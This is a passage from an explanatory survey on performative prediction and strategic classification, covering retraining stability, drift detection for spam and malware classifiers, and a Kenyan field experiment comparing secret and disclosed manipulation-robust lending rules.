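The basic theory assumes that people respond fully to the current model and forget earlier ones. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well. In one of their examples, the average outcome is

1 + εθ + εd,

where d is the average from the previous round. If ε is 0.6 and people have no memory, the last term disappears and retraining settles at 2.5. With memory, the newly trained θ equals d, so the two effects combine to 1.2 and the model grows without limit. In this example, memory lowers the limit on ε from 1 to ½.

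Slow reactions can also help retraining settle. Brown and colleagues describe a population whose data mix the previous round's data with a fresh response to the current model. If the mixture is half and half, the navigation app's forecasts, which diverged before, now settle quickly. Starting from a delay of 10, the forecasts are 0, 10, 4, 4.6 and 4.54. Drivers still overreact, but only half of the overreaction shows up before the next retraining.

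An operator could instead keep each model in use until the data stop changing before retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges, although in general the number of rounds they can guarantee is higher than for retraining every round. If some groups react later than others, both methods take a similar number of rounds, but waiting requires fewer retrainings.

### Who adapts faster?

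The best strategy for each side can depend on which one adapts faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past it. But if the operator retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a message designed for the current filter will soon face a different one. The spammers then lead the Stackelberg game and the operator follows, so spammers do best to choose messages with the operator's reaction in mind.

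Zrnic and colleagues show that both sides can gain from this reversal. In one of their models, people can shift their features by a total of up to 2, and the operator predicts an outcome from the shifted features. The operator should give the features less weight the further people shift them. After a shift of m, the best weight is 1/(1 + m²) times the honest weight, which is the best weight when nobody shifts. The table uses an honest weight of 1, so people gain m/(1 + m²) in score.

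| Who leads | Shift | Weight | Gain in score | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If people lead, they limit their shift because they would lose more from the lower weight than they gained from shifting further. But they all have to hold back together. Once the weight is 0.5, any one person would gain by shifting the full 2, since one person's data hardly affect the next model. Some ride-hailing drivers have coordinated like this by logging off together to trigger higher fares, but thousands of unconnected spammers probably couldn't. The operator's model also has no intercept. With one, the operator could subtract a shift that everyone makes, as the lender did with credit scores.

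### When people respond too strongly

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that finding the stable point is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient solution. It remains hard even when εβ/γ is barely above 1, the loss is squared error, and the data shift linearly with the model. In the worst case, the number of retrainings any method needs grows exponentially.

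These worst cases involve many parameters. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that the stable point is easy to calculate for a single forecast with a linear response. In the diverging example, the first two retrainings change the forecast by +10 and −12. The ratio of these changes, −1.2, is the strength of the feedback, so the stable forecast is 10/(1 + 1.2) ≈ 4.55. After two retrainings, the operator can switch directly to this forecast, provided that drivers' reactions haven't changed.

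Hardt also shows that a ridge penalty can stop the swings. A penalty of size δ changes the update to (10 − 1.2θ)/(1 + δ), which converges if δ is more than 0.2. With δ = 0.5, the forecast settles at 3.70. This is too low, but an operator who has measured the feedback can correct it to 4.55.

Keeping old data also helps retraining settle. If the app retrains on the data from every round so far, instead of only the latest, its forecasts are 0, 10, 4, 4.4 and 4.48. For losses like the squared error used here, retraining on all past data is a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the operator judges each case with a model chosen at random from those any no-regret algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable however people respond, even if their response jumps at a cut-off. Stability still doesn't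 guarantee accuracy, and they cite cases in which a stable point has the highest possible performative risk.

Trying out many models is slow, since a large platform might deploy only a few dozen new ones a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number needed to roughly d × log(1/α) in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, where d is the number of parameters and α is the allowed error. For ten parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70, ignoring constants. The method is less promising for large neural networks, which have far more parameters and lack the convex loss it requires.

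Several operators can also destabilise one another. Suppose two navigation apps forecast delays on the same road, and the average delay for each app's users is 10 minus 0.5 times its own forecast minus 0.6 times the other's. Either app would settle if the other stopped retraining. If both start at 0 and retrain together, each forecasts 10, then −1, then 11.1, and the swings keep growing. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) collects such effects in a matrix and shows that retraining converges if the matrix's *spectral radius*, the long-run factor by which repeated updates grow or shrink, is below 1. The swings grow in this example because the spectral radius is 1.1.

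### What if evaders invent new features?

In all these examples, people change the values of features that the model already measures. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. A group that invents code words breaks this assumption. If Instagram had lifted its ban on certain tags and brought it back a year later, users would have responded differently, because they would already have had hundreds of variants to switch to.

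Hardt's results apply only if a new model changes how common each kind of case is, without introducing kinds that were impossible before. A newly invented word violates this condition. Past data contain no examples of it, so they can't show what weight it should have.

Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for no-regret algorithms allows the response to change arbitrarily over time, but it compares the operator's models only with the best single model of the same type. If the operator's features don't include future code words, the comparison excludes a filter that recognises all of them, however well it might perform. Adding each word as a feature when it appears changes the set of possible models, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

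Retraining can also settle on a useless filter. If every ivory seller could disguise their listings perfectly, without effort or expense, the filter with the fewest errors would pass everything, because most listings are legal. Retraining would keep returning that filter.

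## How do security tools notice and follow deliberate change?

Retraining helps only if a classifier's owner notices that the target has changed and can get correctly labelled examples of its new form. Both are hard in computer security. To label a suspicious program, someone has to run it in a sealed test environment or have an expert examine it. Alam and colleagues describe long queues for the test environments and an even greater shortage of experts. By one estimate, an average company can handle about 80 samples a day.

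### Alarms that depend on labels

The simplest drift alarm tracks the classifier's error rate. Suppose a filter normally gets 5% of cases wrong, and its owner checks its latest 500 decisions. Chance alone makes the error rate in a sample that size vary with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off at about 8%. Other alarms compare two time windows, such as this month and last month, and go off if the error rates differ by more than chance would explain.

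These alarms need correct labels. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, point out that error-rate alarms are the most common type but suit malware poorly, because labels usually arrive late. If labels take six weeks, the alarm is at least six weeks late, and the filter keeps missing the new malware in the meantime.

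An owner can also compare the features in two time windows without labels, for example by training another classifier to tell last month's samples from this month's. The two months look alike if this classifier does no better than guessing. If it does much better, the samples have changed, but the only cause may be a new version of Android that altered many legitimate apps at once. The owner then needs labels to find out whether the filter has become less accurate, so each false alarm uses up some labels.

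Kalný and colleagues look for change in how a classifier makes its decisions. They train a new decision tree, which classifies a sample through a series of yes-or-no tests, on each two-month period of Windows malware, and compare how heavily successive trees rely on each feature. In tests on six malware families (groups of closely related programs), this was the only version whose signal correlated positively with changes in accuracy for every pair of families. However, no method was best for every pair, and training each new tree requires newly labeled samples.

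### A hidden second classifier

Sethi and Kantardzic designed the Predict-Detect method specifically for adversarial drift. It divides the informative features between two classifiers. One makes all the decisions that outsiders can see, and the other stays hidden and serves only as a check.

Suppose a marketplace's visible filter judges ivory listings by their wording, while a hidden one uses the postage cost and the number of bids. Sellers can learn by experimenting which wordings get through, but not that postage matters, because the hidden filter doesn't affect what happens to their listings. When they disguise the wording to get past the visible filter, the hidden one may still flag the listing. A rise in such cases suggests that sellers are evading the visible filter, and the marketplace can measure it without knowing which listings are really ivory.

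To divide the features, Sethi and Kantardzic rank them by how well each separates the two classes in the training data, then deal them out alternately so that both classifiers get some good ones. They use held-back training data to measure how often the two classifiers normally disagree. After that, they update a running average with each new case:

new average = (1 − 1/N) × old average + (1/N) × d,

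where d is 1 if the classifiers disagree about the case and 0 if they agree. A larger N makes the average respond more slowly. The alarm goes off when the average is more than three standard deviations from normal. If the classifiers normally disagree on 5% of cases, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point and N is 500, an attack that raises disagreement to 30% would set off the alarm after about 64 cases.

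An expert then labels the next N cases. If the labels confirm that the visible classifier has become less accurate, the owner retrains both classifiers on those cases. Otherwise, the owner treats the alert as a false alarm and changes nothing.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on artificial data, mouse movements by people and bots, phishing and harmless web pages, and handwritten digits. Each test used a stream of 20,000 cases, half of them malicious. For the digits, one class stood in for the malicious cases. A simulated attack on the visible classifier began halfway through each stream. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream. The uncertainty alarm, their earlier method, counts the cases that a classifier labels with low confidence.

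| Data | No updates | Uncertainty alarm | Hidden classifier, same split kept | Hidden classifier, new split | Every label known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

The accuracy figures without updates overstate how well the classifiers worked after the attack, because half of each stream came before it. If the web page classifier was right 95% of the time before the attack, it was right only about 43% of the time afterwards.

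Disagreement with the hidden classifier revealed all four attacks, while the uncertainty alarm missed them. Each alarm required 500 labels, or 2.5% of the stream, and false alarms raised the total to as much as 5%. In longer tests with five attacks in a row, Predict-Detect was right 88 to 97% of the time with labels for 5 to 7% of cases. Without updates, accuracy was 51 to 55%.

After an attack, the owner can keep the same division between hidden and visible features or make a new one. A new division was usually slightly more accurate, but it moves some hidden features into the visible classifier, where attackers can learn about them. Hiding a quarter of the features worked about as well as hiding half, but hiding only a tenth caused more false alarms.

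Holding features back makes the visible classifier less accurate and easier to evade. Across five security datasets, the largest drop in accuracy from using half the features ranged from 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that these drawbacks can be worth accepting, because attacks that get past a classifier that checks every feature look just like legitimate cases and so are harder to notice and learn from. They also warn that attackers may try to evade the drift alarm.

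These results come entirely from simulations in which legitimate cases never changed, so they don't show how many false alarms a new version of Android would cause. The method also needs two sets of features that are each informative and don't change together. If sellers who reword a listing also tend to change the postage, the two filters will agree more often and the alarm will be weaker. The method also depends on keeping the hidden classifier's choice of features secret, and someone could leak it.

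### Testing in time order

Simulated attacks can't show how quickly real detectors go out of date. To measure that, researchers have to train a detector on old samples and test it on newer ones. Many instead mixed samples from all periods and split them at random, which let the detector train on malware newer than the samples it was tested on. Training on one member of a malware family can make the rest of the family easy to recognise, so this error can greatly raise a detector's score.

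Malware researchers usually report the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that unrealistic tests commonly inflated the published F1 scores of Android malware detectors, which had reached 0.99. For comparison, a detector that finds half the malware and never flags a harmless app has an F1 score of 0.67.

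Some of the same researchers later repeated the work on a larger set of 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024, *TESSERACT*, extended version). They tested Drebin, a well-known detector that examines an app's code and requested permissions without running the app. Drebin scored 0.85 when all five years were mixed together, but 0.47 when it was trained on 2014 and tested on the next four years. A neural network that used the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

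A detector's score also depends on the share of malware in the test. Drebin scored 0.98 when the training and test data both mixed apps from different years and were 90% malware, partly because the test had few harmless apps to flag by mistake. Kan and colleagues therefore require a realistic share of malware in the test and training samples that are all older than the test samples. They also require the harmless and malicious apps in each test period to come from the same dates, because otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones.

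### How fast do malware detectors decay?

The table shows average F1 scores for the two Android detectors in each year after their training in 2014, with no updates.

| Test year | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the last three months of 2018, the scores averaged only 0.14 and 0.13. Precision held steady for the first two years, when the decline came from missed malware. Over all four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones.

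Detectors for other file types decayed less. A Windows detector trained on the first three months of 2017 averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. A detector for malicious PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks, though Kan and colleagues note that ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear.

Some of this decay has causes other than evasion, because malware authors also fix bugs and add functions, and their programming tools change. Those who did try to avoid detection were responding to the security products of their day, not to the two detectors in the test. The figures therefore measure how quickly an unattended detector goes out of date, not how quickly one would fail if attackers targeted it.

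### Which samples should an expert see?

One way to limit the damage is to withhold a detector's doubtful decisions. Transcend, a method from 2017, measures how unusual a new sample is compared with known malware and, separately, with known harmless programs. Suppose a detector classifies an app as malware, but only 8 of 1,000 known malicious apps are at least as unusual as this one. The app's *p-value* for malware is then 0.008. If this is below a threshold the owner chose beforehand, the app goes into quarantine until an expert can check it.

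The detector's confidence is a poor substitute for this comparison. Its probabilities for "malware" and "harmless" always add to 1, so one of them can be high even for an app unlike anything in the training data. Such an app would have a low p-value for both classes. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Transcend's original thresholds were badly calibrated and that a later revision, Transcendent, replaced them with a statistically sounder way of rejecting samples.

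Quarantining samples doesn't by itself improve the detector. In *active learning*, the owner picks the new samples likely to be most useful for training, asks experts to label them, and retrains the detector with the results. Owners often pick the samples whose classification is least certain. Kan and colleagues compared several approaches over the four test years, retraining monthly in those that used expert labels.

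| Approach | Apps for experts to check | Drebin F1 | Neural network F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Quarantine with Transcendent | 29,391 (Drebin) or 35,127 (network) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

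The scores in this table are averages of monthly scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.47 and 0.36 from the earlier time-ordered test.

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, achieved nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. Labelling them all would mean about 140 apps a day, well above the estimated capacity of an average company. Quarantine required far more checking than the 1% option and improved the scores less, but its purpose is different: to hold back doubtful decisions before they can do harm. An owner could also retrain the classifier on the experts' verdicts on quarantined apps, which this comparison did not include.

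The mix of training data also affects the workload. When Kan and colleagues left out some harmless apps to raise the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 55%, the number of quarantined apps fell to 10,891 and the F1 score rose slightly, to 0.56.

With Predict-Detect, the owner can use disagreement between the two classifiers to choose which samples to label. Sethi and Kantardzic tried this on artificial data in which one case in ten was malicious. After an alarm, they could label 50 of 500 cases. When they chose at random, 10% of the labelled cases were malicious. When they chose up to half of the 50 from cases where the classifiers disagreed, 43% of the labelled cases were malicious, and the F1 score over the whole stream rose from 0.72 to 0.86.

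### Can a detector label its own samples?

While waiting for experts to label new samples, an owner can retrain a detector on its own most confident decisions. But the detector may then learn its own mistakes as if they were correct. DroidEvolver, an earlier malware detector that worked this way, deteriorated badly when other researchers tested it with a realistic share of malware.

ADAPT, the method of Alam and colleagues, tries to prevent this. Each month it goes through four steps:

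1. The detector classifies the new samples and keeps the labels in which it has enough confidence. The threshold is lower for malware than for harmless programs.
2. The method makes altered copies of the training samples by swapping in feature values from others of the same class. It discards any copy that the detector now classifies differently.
3. It blends random pairs of samples, and where possible their labels, which makes the detector less overconfident.
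4. It retrains the detector on all of these together with the original expert-labelled data.

In one Android test, the best thresholds were 0.97 for harmless apps and 0.70 for malware. Alam and colleagues defend the difference by pointing out that harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware, while malware has every reason to look harmless. An apparently harmless app therefore needs stronger evidence before the detector learns from it. The thresholds also follow the detector's average confidence in each class:

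new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × old threshold.

If λ is 0.5 and average confidence in malware decisions falls to 0.60, a threshold of 0.70 drops to 0.65. The detector can then keep learning from malware that has started to look different.

Without any new expert labels, ADAPT raised the F1 score of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, from 0.45 to 0.57 on Android apps from July 2020 to December 2021. The detector still missed 57% of the malware. On apps from 2013 to 2018, described by features designed to drift less, ADAPT cut the share of missed malware from 43% to 22%. But it also increased the share of harmless apps flagged as malware from 1.0% to 2.3%, because the training data included more and more mislabeled harmless apps over the years. On Windows and PDF files, where the detector's performance had declined little, the F1 score rose by at most 0.012.

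Alam and colleagues also tested XGBoost with 50 expert labels a month.

| Use of the 50 labels | 2020–21 apps: F1 | Malware missed | 2013–18 apps: F1 | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.63 | 48% | 0.79 | 24% |
| Least certain samples | 0.81 | 29% | 0.89 | 16% |
| Least certain samples, plus ADAPT | 0.82 | 28% | 0.89 | 10% |

Choosing the right samples for experts to label affected the F1 score much more than self-labelling did. Adding ADAPT reduced the amount of malware missed among the older apps, but it roughly doubled the number of harmless ones flagged. Even the best combination missed more than a quarter of the malware in the newer collection.

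Michel and colleagues object to the cycle of detecting drift and retraining, because a new model is already out of date when it goes into use. They instead select features for their stability before training. In the last period of a test on network attacks, a detector with these features scored 0.60 on their measure of lasting performance, against 0.38 with standard features. This approach depends on finding features that attackers can't easily change, such as some aspects of how a program behaves.

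### False signals of drift

Retraining whenever the data change exposes a classifier to poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading cases to the data. These cases can cause a false alarm, which makes the classifier adapt to a pattern that isn't real. If the target really is changing at the time, they can slow or stop the classifier's adaptation. Self-labelling is particularly exposed because no expert checks the new training examples. Alam and colleagues leave defences against deliberate poisoning to future work.

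One drift detector designed to resist such poisoning uses a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct cases from a compressed description. The reconstruction error is small when new cases resemble the old ones. The detector follows the trend in this error from one batch to the next, and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one. Training limits the influence of extreme cases and switches off inputs that look corrupted, so that poisoned cases don't change what counts as normal.

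The robust detector's designers compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, after mislabeling between 5% and 25% of the cases. Classifiers using the standard detectors often ended up about as accurate as guessing, while those using the robust detector lost the least accuracy on all 12 streams. The wrong labels were random, so this test doesn't show how well the detector would cope with an attacker who chose them carefully. The detector also performed well in a second test, where the false cases formed consistent patterns, although these did more damage than scattered wrong labels.

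The design also relies on poisoned cases being a small, intermittent part of the data, while real drift keeps growing. A new evasion method may be just as rare at first, so a detector that discounts small numbers of odd cases is harder to poison but may be slower to notice the first people who evade the filter.

Predict-Detect addresses part of this problem by requiring expert labels before any retraining. The owner retrains only if the labels show a real fall in accuracy, so attackers can't force retraining just by setting off a false alarm. They can still waste the experts' time. An average company's analysts can check 80 samples a day, so 500 cases would take them more than six days.

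## Can a rule anticipate evasion well enough to be made public?

Designers of malware detectors mostly respond to evasion after it has begun. A designer who knew how much effort it takes to change each feature could allow for evasion in advance, and might then be able to publish the rule. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe what they believe is the first field test of this idea, with 1,557 phone users in Kenya.

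### An app that paid people to change their behaviour

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps, which decide how much to lend based on how the applicant uses the phone. Some borrowers have learned to exploit this. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

Björkegren and colleagues built an app, Smart Sensing, that collected similar data. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid rewards instead. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, the battery level and the apps installed. Each week it offered every participant a randomly chosen "challenge", and the researchers sent the earnings by mobile money.

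The study ran for 27 weeks (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). In some of the first 19 weeks, participants received a flat payment with no conditions, which showed their natural behaviour. In the others, the app offered a random price for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. A few participants lost money for each action instead. In the last eight weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. The earlier challenges provided the data for building complete decision rules, which these last challenges tested.

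### Which behaviours are cheap to fake?

The model uses the same quadratic costs as the lender's example, so a person who earns β for each unit of a behaviour changes it by β/c. Researchers can therefore estimate c by varying the payment at random. If a payment of 1 cent per call leads people to make two extra calls a week, c is 0.5. The table gives some of the estimates and the responses they imply.

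| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls made that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to fake than calls, which cost more. Making calls was easier than getting other people to call. More complex measures, such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day, hardly changed. The estimated cost of manipulating the average length of a call was over 3 million.

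The very high cost figures may only mean that the experiment could not detect a response, because the estimation method pulls uncertain responses towards zero. The data were noisy even for texts, where a direct estimate of the response was 25 extra texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16.

Changing one behaviour can also change another. Participants who earned money for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were too uncertain to use, so the final model omits them.

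People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it will cause

A standard linear rule predicts the right payment y from natural behaviour x. It has an intercept α and weights β, which the researcher chooses to minimise the average of

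(y − α − βx)².

Once people know the rule, their behaviour is no longer x but

x + C⁻¹β,

where C is a table (a matrix) of manipulation costs. If side effects are ignored, this just means that each behaviour shifts by its weight divided by its cost. The *strategy-robust* rule minimises the error on the shifted behaviour instead:

(y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))².

The weights now determine both the prediction and how people behave. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure, the software predicts how people would respond to each candidate set of weights and keeps the set with the lowest error. It has no measure of each person's ability to fake, so it averages over many random draws from the estimated range of ability. As with the credit score, differences in this ability usually lead it to give less weight to behaviours that are easy to fake.

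The two rules for guessing income show the difference. The weights are in US cents per action.

| Behaviour | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

By the model's estimates, the standard rule's weight on texts sent gives a typical participant an incentive to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035), compared with only about 3 fewer under the robust rule. Both rules put a large weight on calls, which are harder to fake.

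### What happened when participants saw the rule

In the final weeks, participants were randomly assigned a characteristic for the app to guess, a rule for guessing it, and whether they could see the rule. The characteristics included income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill. Participants in the secret condition learned only what the app was guessing and how much they could earn. The others also saw the rule's formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders. Every rule used at most three behaviours, partly so that people could understand it on a small screen.

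The table shows the root mean squared error in dollars, which is the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Situation | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to natural behaviour | 3.66 (0.02) | 3.74 (0.02) |
| In use, kept secret | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| In use, disclosed | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |

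Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). Switching to the robust rule therefore cut the increase in error over the secret standard rule by 59%, although this estimate is imprecise (standard error 18.7 points). The robust rule's own error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when secret.

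Participants who couldn't see the formula were poor at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with about 75% when people saw the formula.

When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule's advantage was statistically significant across all the characteristics together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495). This advantage may be larger than usual, because the researchers favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed.

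The harm to accuracy from disclosing the rule is less certain than the advantage of the robust rule. The appendix repeats the comparison without participants whom the app had earlier paid to change a behaviour used in their rule. Among the rest, the standard rule had a higher error when secret (5.12) than when disclosed (4.68), though the secret figure is very imprecise. The disclosed robust rule still had a lower error (4.11) than the disclosed standard rule.

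Phone use also predicted some of the characteristics poorly. Ten behaviours together explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Even without manipulation, a rule that explains 3% of the variation has only about 1.5% less error than paying everyone the average. Other characteristics may have been easier to predict, but anyone considering publishing such a rule should first check that it would still do better than a flat payment.

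### How precisely must the costs be known?

The model badly overestimated how much disclosure would harm the standard rules, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules, $4.02, was close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that lead to a lot of manipulation, so it may not need precise cost estimates.

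Asking people is a cheaper way to estimate costs than running an experiment. The researchers had 13 experts and 158 online workers predict how Kenyan phone users would respond to various payments. The costs estimated from these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. In a simulation of the income challenge, they still provided about four-fifths of the improvement that the experimental costs did, but they provided none for intelligence.

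Lenders often see each applicant only once, but the experiment followed people for weeks. When the researchers kept just one randomly chosen paid week per person and averaged the results over many draws, they estimated almost the same costs. This is encouraging for lenders, although a single draw would be much noisier than the average.

### Is secrecy a substitute?

Secrecy looks better on the figures from Kenya, where even the standard rule did better when secret than the robust rule did when disclosed. But people had only six days to work out each secret rule, and little information to work from. Björkegren and colleagues argue that people may learn to game a secret rule over a longer period, and that the rule could then fail without warning. European data protection law also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

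Operators usually combine secrecy with retraining, but retraining can fail to settle on a stable rule even when the rule is public. In a simulation using the Kenyan cost estimates, repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, it ended up worse than the original rule. Operators can also miss the problem if they check only the training data. In an artificial example designed to make manipulation matter, each retrained rule had a squared error below 2 on its training data and above 1,000 once people responded to the rule. The robust rule's error was about 7 in both cases.

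Delays in detecting manipulation make this worse. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight note that a social media platform may take years to learn that foreign actors gamed its ranking. They also cite a Colombian welfare programme whose eligibility rule became known to local officials. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. This is an argument against relying on secrecy, and equally against publishing a rule that its designer has not prepared for manipulation.

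### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the *price of opacity* as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the classifier in use and f̂ is what people think it is. The first term is the error rate when people respond to their guess, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real classifier.

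The earlier threshold example shows that a small mistake in the guess can have a large effect. True scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those of at least 0.5 qualify an applicant, and nobody will raise a score by more than 0.2.

| Threshold in use | What applicants think it is | Wrong decisions if disclosed | Wrong decisions if secret | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
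| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 20% | 0% | −20 points |

With a threshold of 0.7, qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 all fail if they guess that it is 0.68, although this guess is wrong for only 2% of possible scores. If they guess 0.72, only those just above 0.5 fail, because they think they can't reach the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the people who aim too low are unqualified, so their mistake improves the institution's accuracy.

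In this model, secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive if secrecy changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the disclosed classifier gets wrong. Secrecy can correct no more errors than the disclosed classifier makes, so if it changes more than twice that many decisions, most of the changes must be new errors.

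The experiment used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Simulated applicants guessed the rule from examples of other people's results, then changed their features accordingly. When applicants had few examples, keeping the rule secret added about 9 percentage points to the error rate of a classifier designed to withstand manipulation. With 4,096 examples each, secrecy still added about 4 points. When applicants had few examples, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if the rule had been public.

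Secrecy harmed people with few useful contacts the most. Ghalme and colleagues describe a simulated loan applicant who would have been approved without changing anything. Nearly all of the applicant's contacts had been refused, which gave the applicant a misleading picture of the rule, and the changes the applicant made led to a refusal.

These results seem to contradict those from Kenya, where secrecy reduced the error, probably because the two robust rules work differently. The loan classifier sets a high threshold and relies on qualified people to reach it, so it fails when they don't know what the threshold is. The Kenyan rule mostly gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, which doesn't require anyone to respond. It also pays gradually more for higher scores, so someone who guesses slightly wrong loses only a few cents, while a loan applicant could lose the whole loan.

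### Disclosing part of a rule

An institution could also tell people something true but incomplete. A software firm, for example, might name the topics of a job interview but not the questions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the institution publish a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one. People start with beliefs about which classifier is in use, rule out any not in the set, and respond based on those that remain.

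In one example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and raising a score by d costs d. If the institution discloses its rule, the best threshold it can use is 2. Everyone above 1 then raises their score to 2, and the institution classifies only 55% of people correctly.

Now suppose the institution says only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and people think 1.8 is 90% likely. They then believe that reaching 1.8 gives them a 90% chance of passing. Going on to 2 adds only 10 percentage points, which is worth the effort only to people who already have at least 1.9. These are the qualified people, and because the real threshold is 2, only they pass.

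This perfect accuracy depends on unqualified people wrongly believing that a score of 1.8 will be enough. Those who start between 0.9 and 1.8 all work to reach 1.8 and gain nothing. The institution has told the truth, but it benefits from a mistake it could easily have corrected. It would probably struggle to repeat this, because applicants who scored 1.8 and failed would tell others.

People's responses also depend on how vague their information about the threshold is. Suppose they think every threshold within some range is equally likely. If the range is narrower than 1, anyone who raises their score aims for the top of the range. If it is wider, nobody raises their score, because the effort of each step up outweighs the added chance of passing. The institution then faces no manipulation, but it rejects qualified people whose natural scores fall below the threshold.

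The best choice therefore depends on which errors matter most. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a threshold is at least as strict as the true standard, full disclosure leads to the fewest wrongly rejected people, whatever people believed beforehand. Disclosing nothing never lets in more unqualified people than full disclosure, although partial disclosure sometimes lets in fewer than either. A lender worried about fraud and a welfare office worried about missing people in need could reasonably make opposite decisions about disclosure.

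Secrecy has a further drawback when the classifier keeps changing, because people may respond to old versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers. Hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where a γ closer to 1 means older classifiers count for more. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10.

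### Would the robust rule hold up outside the experiment?

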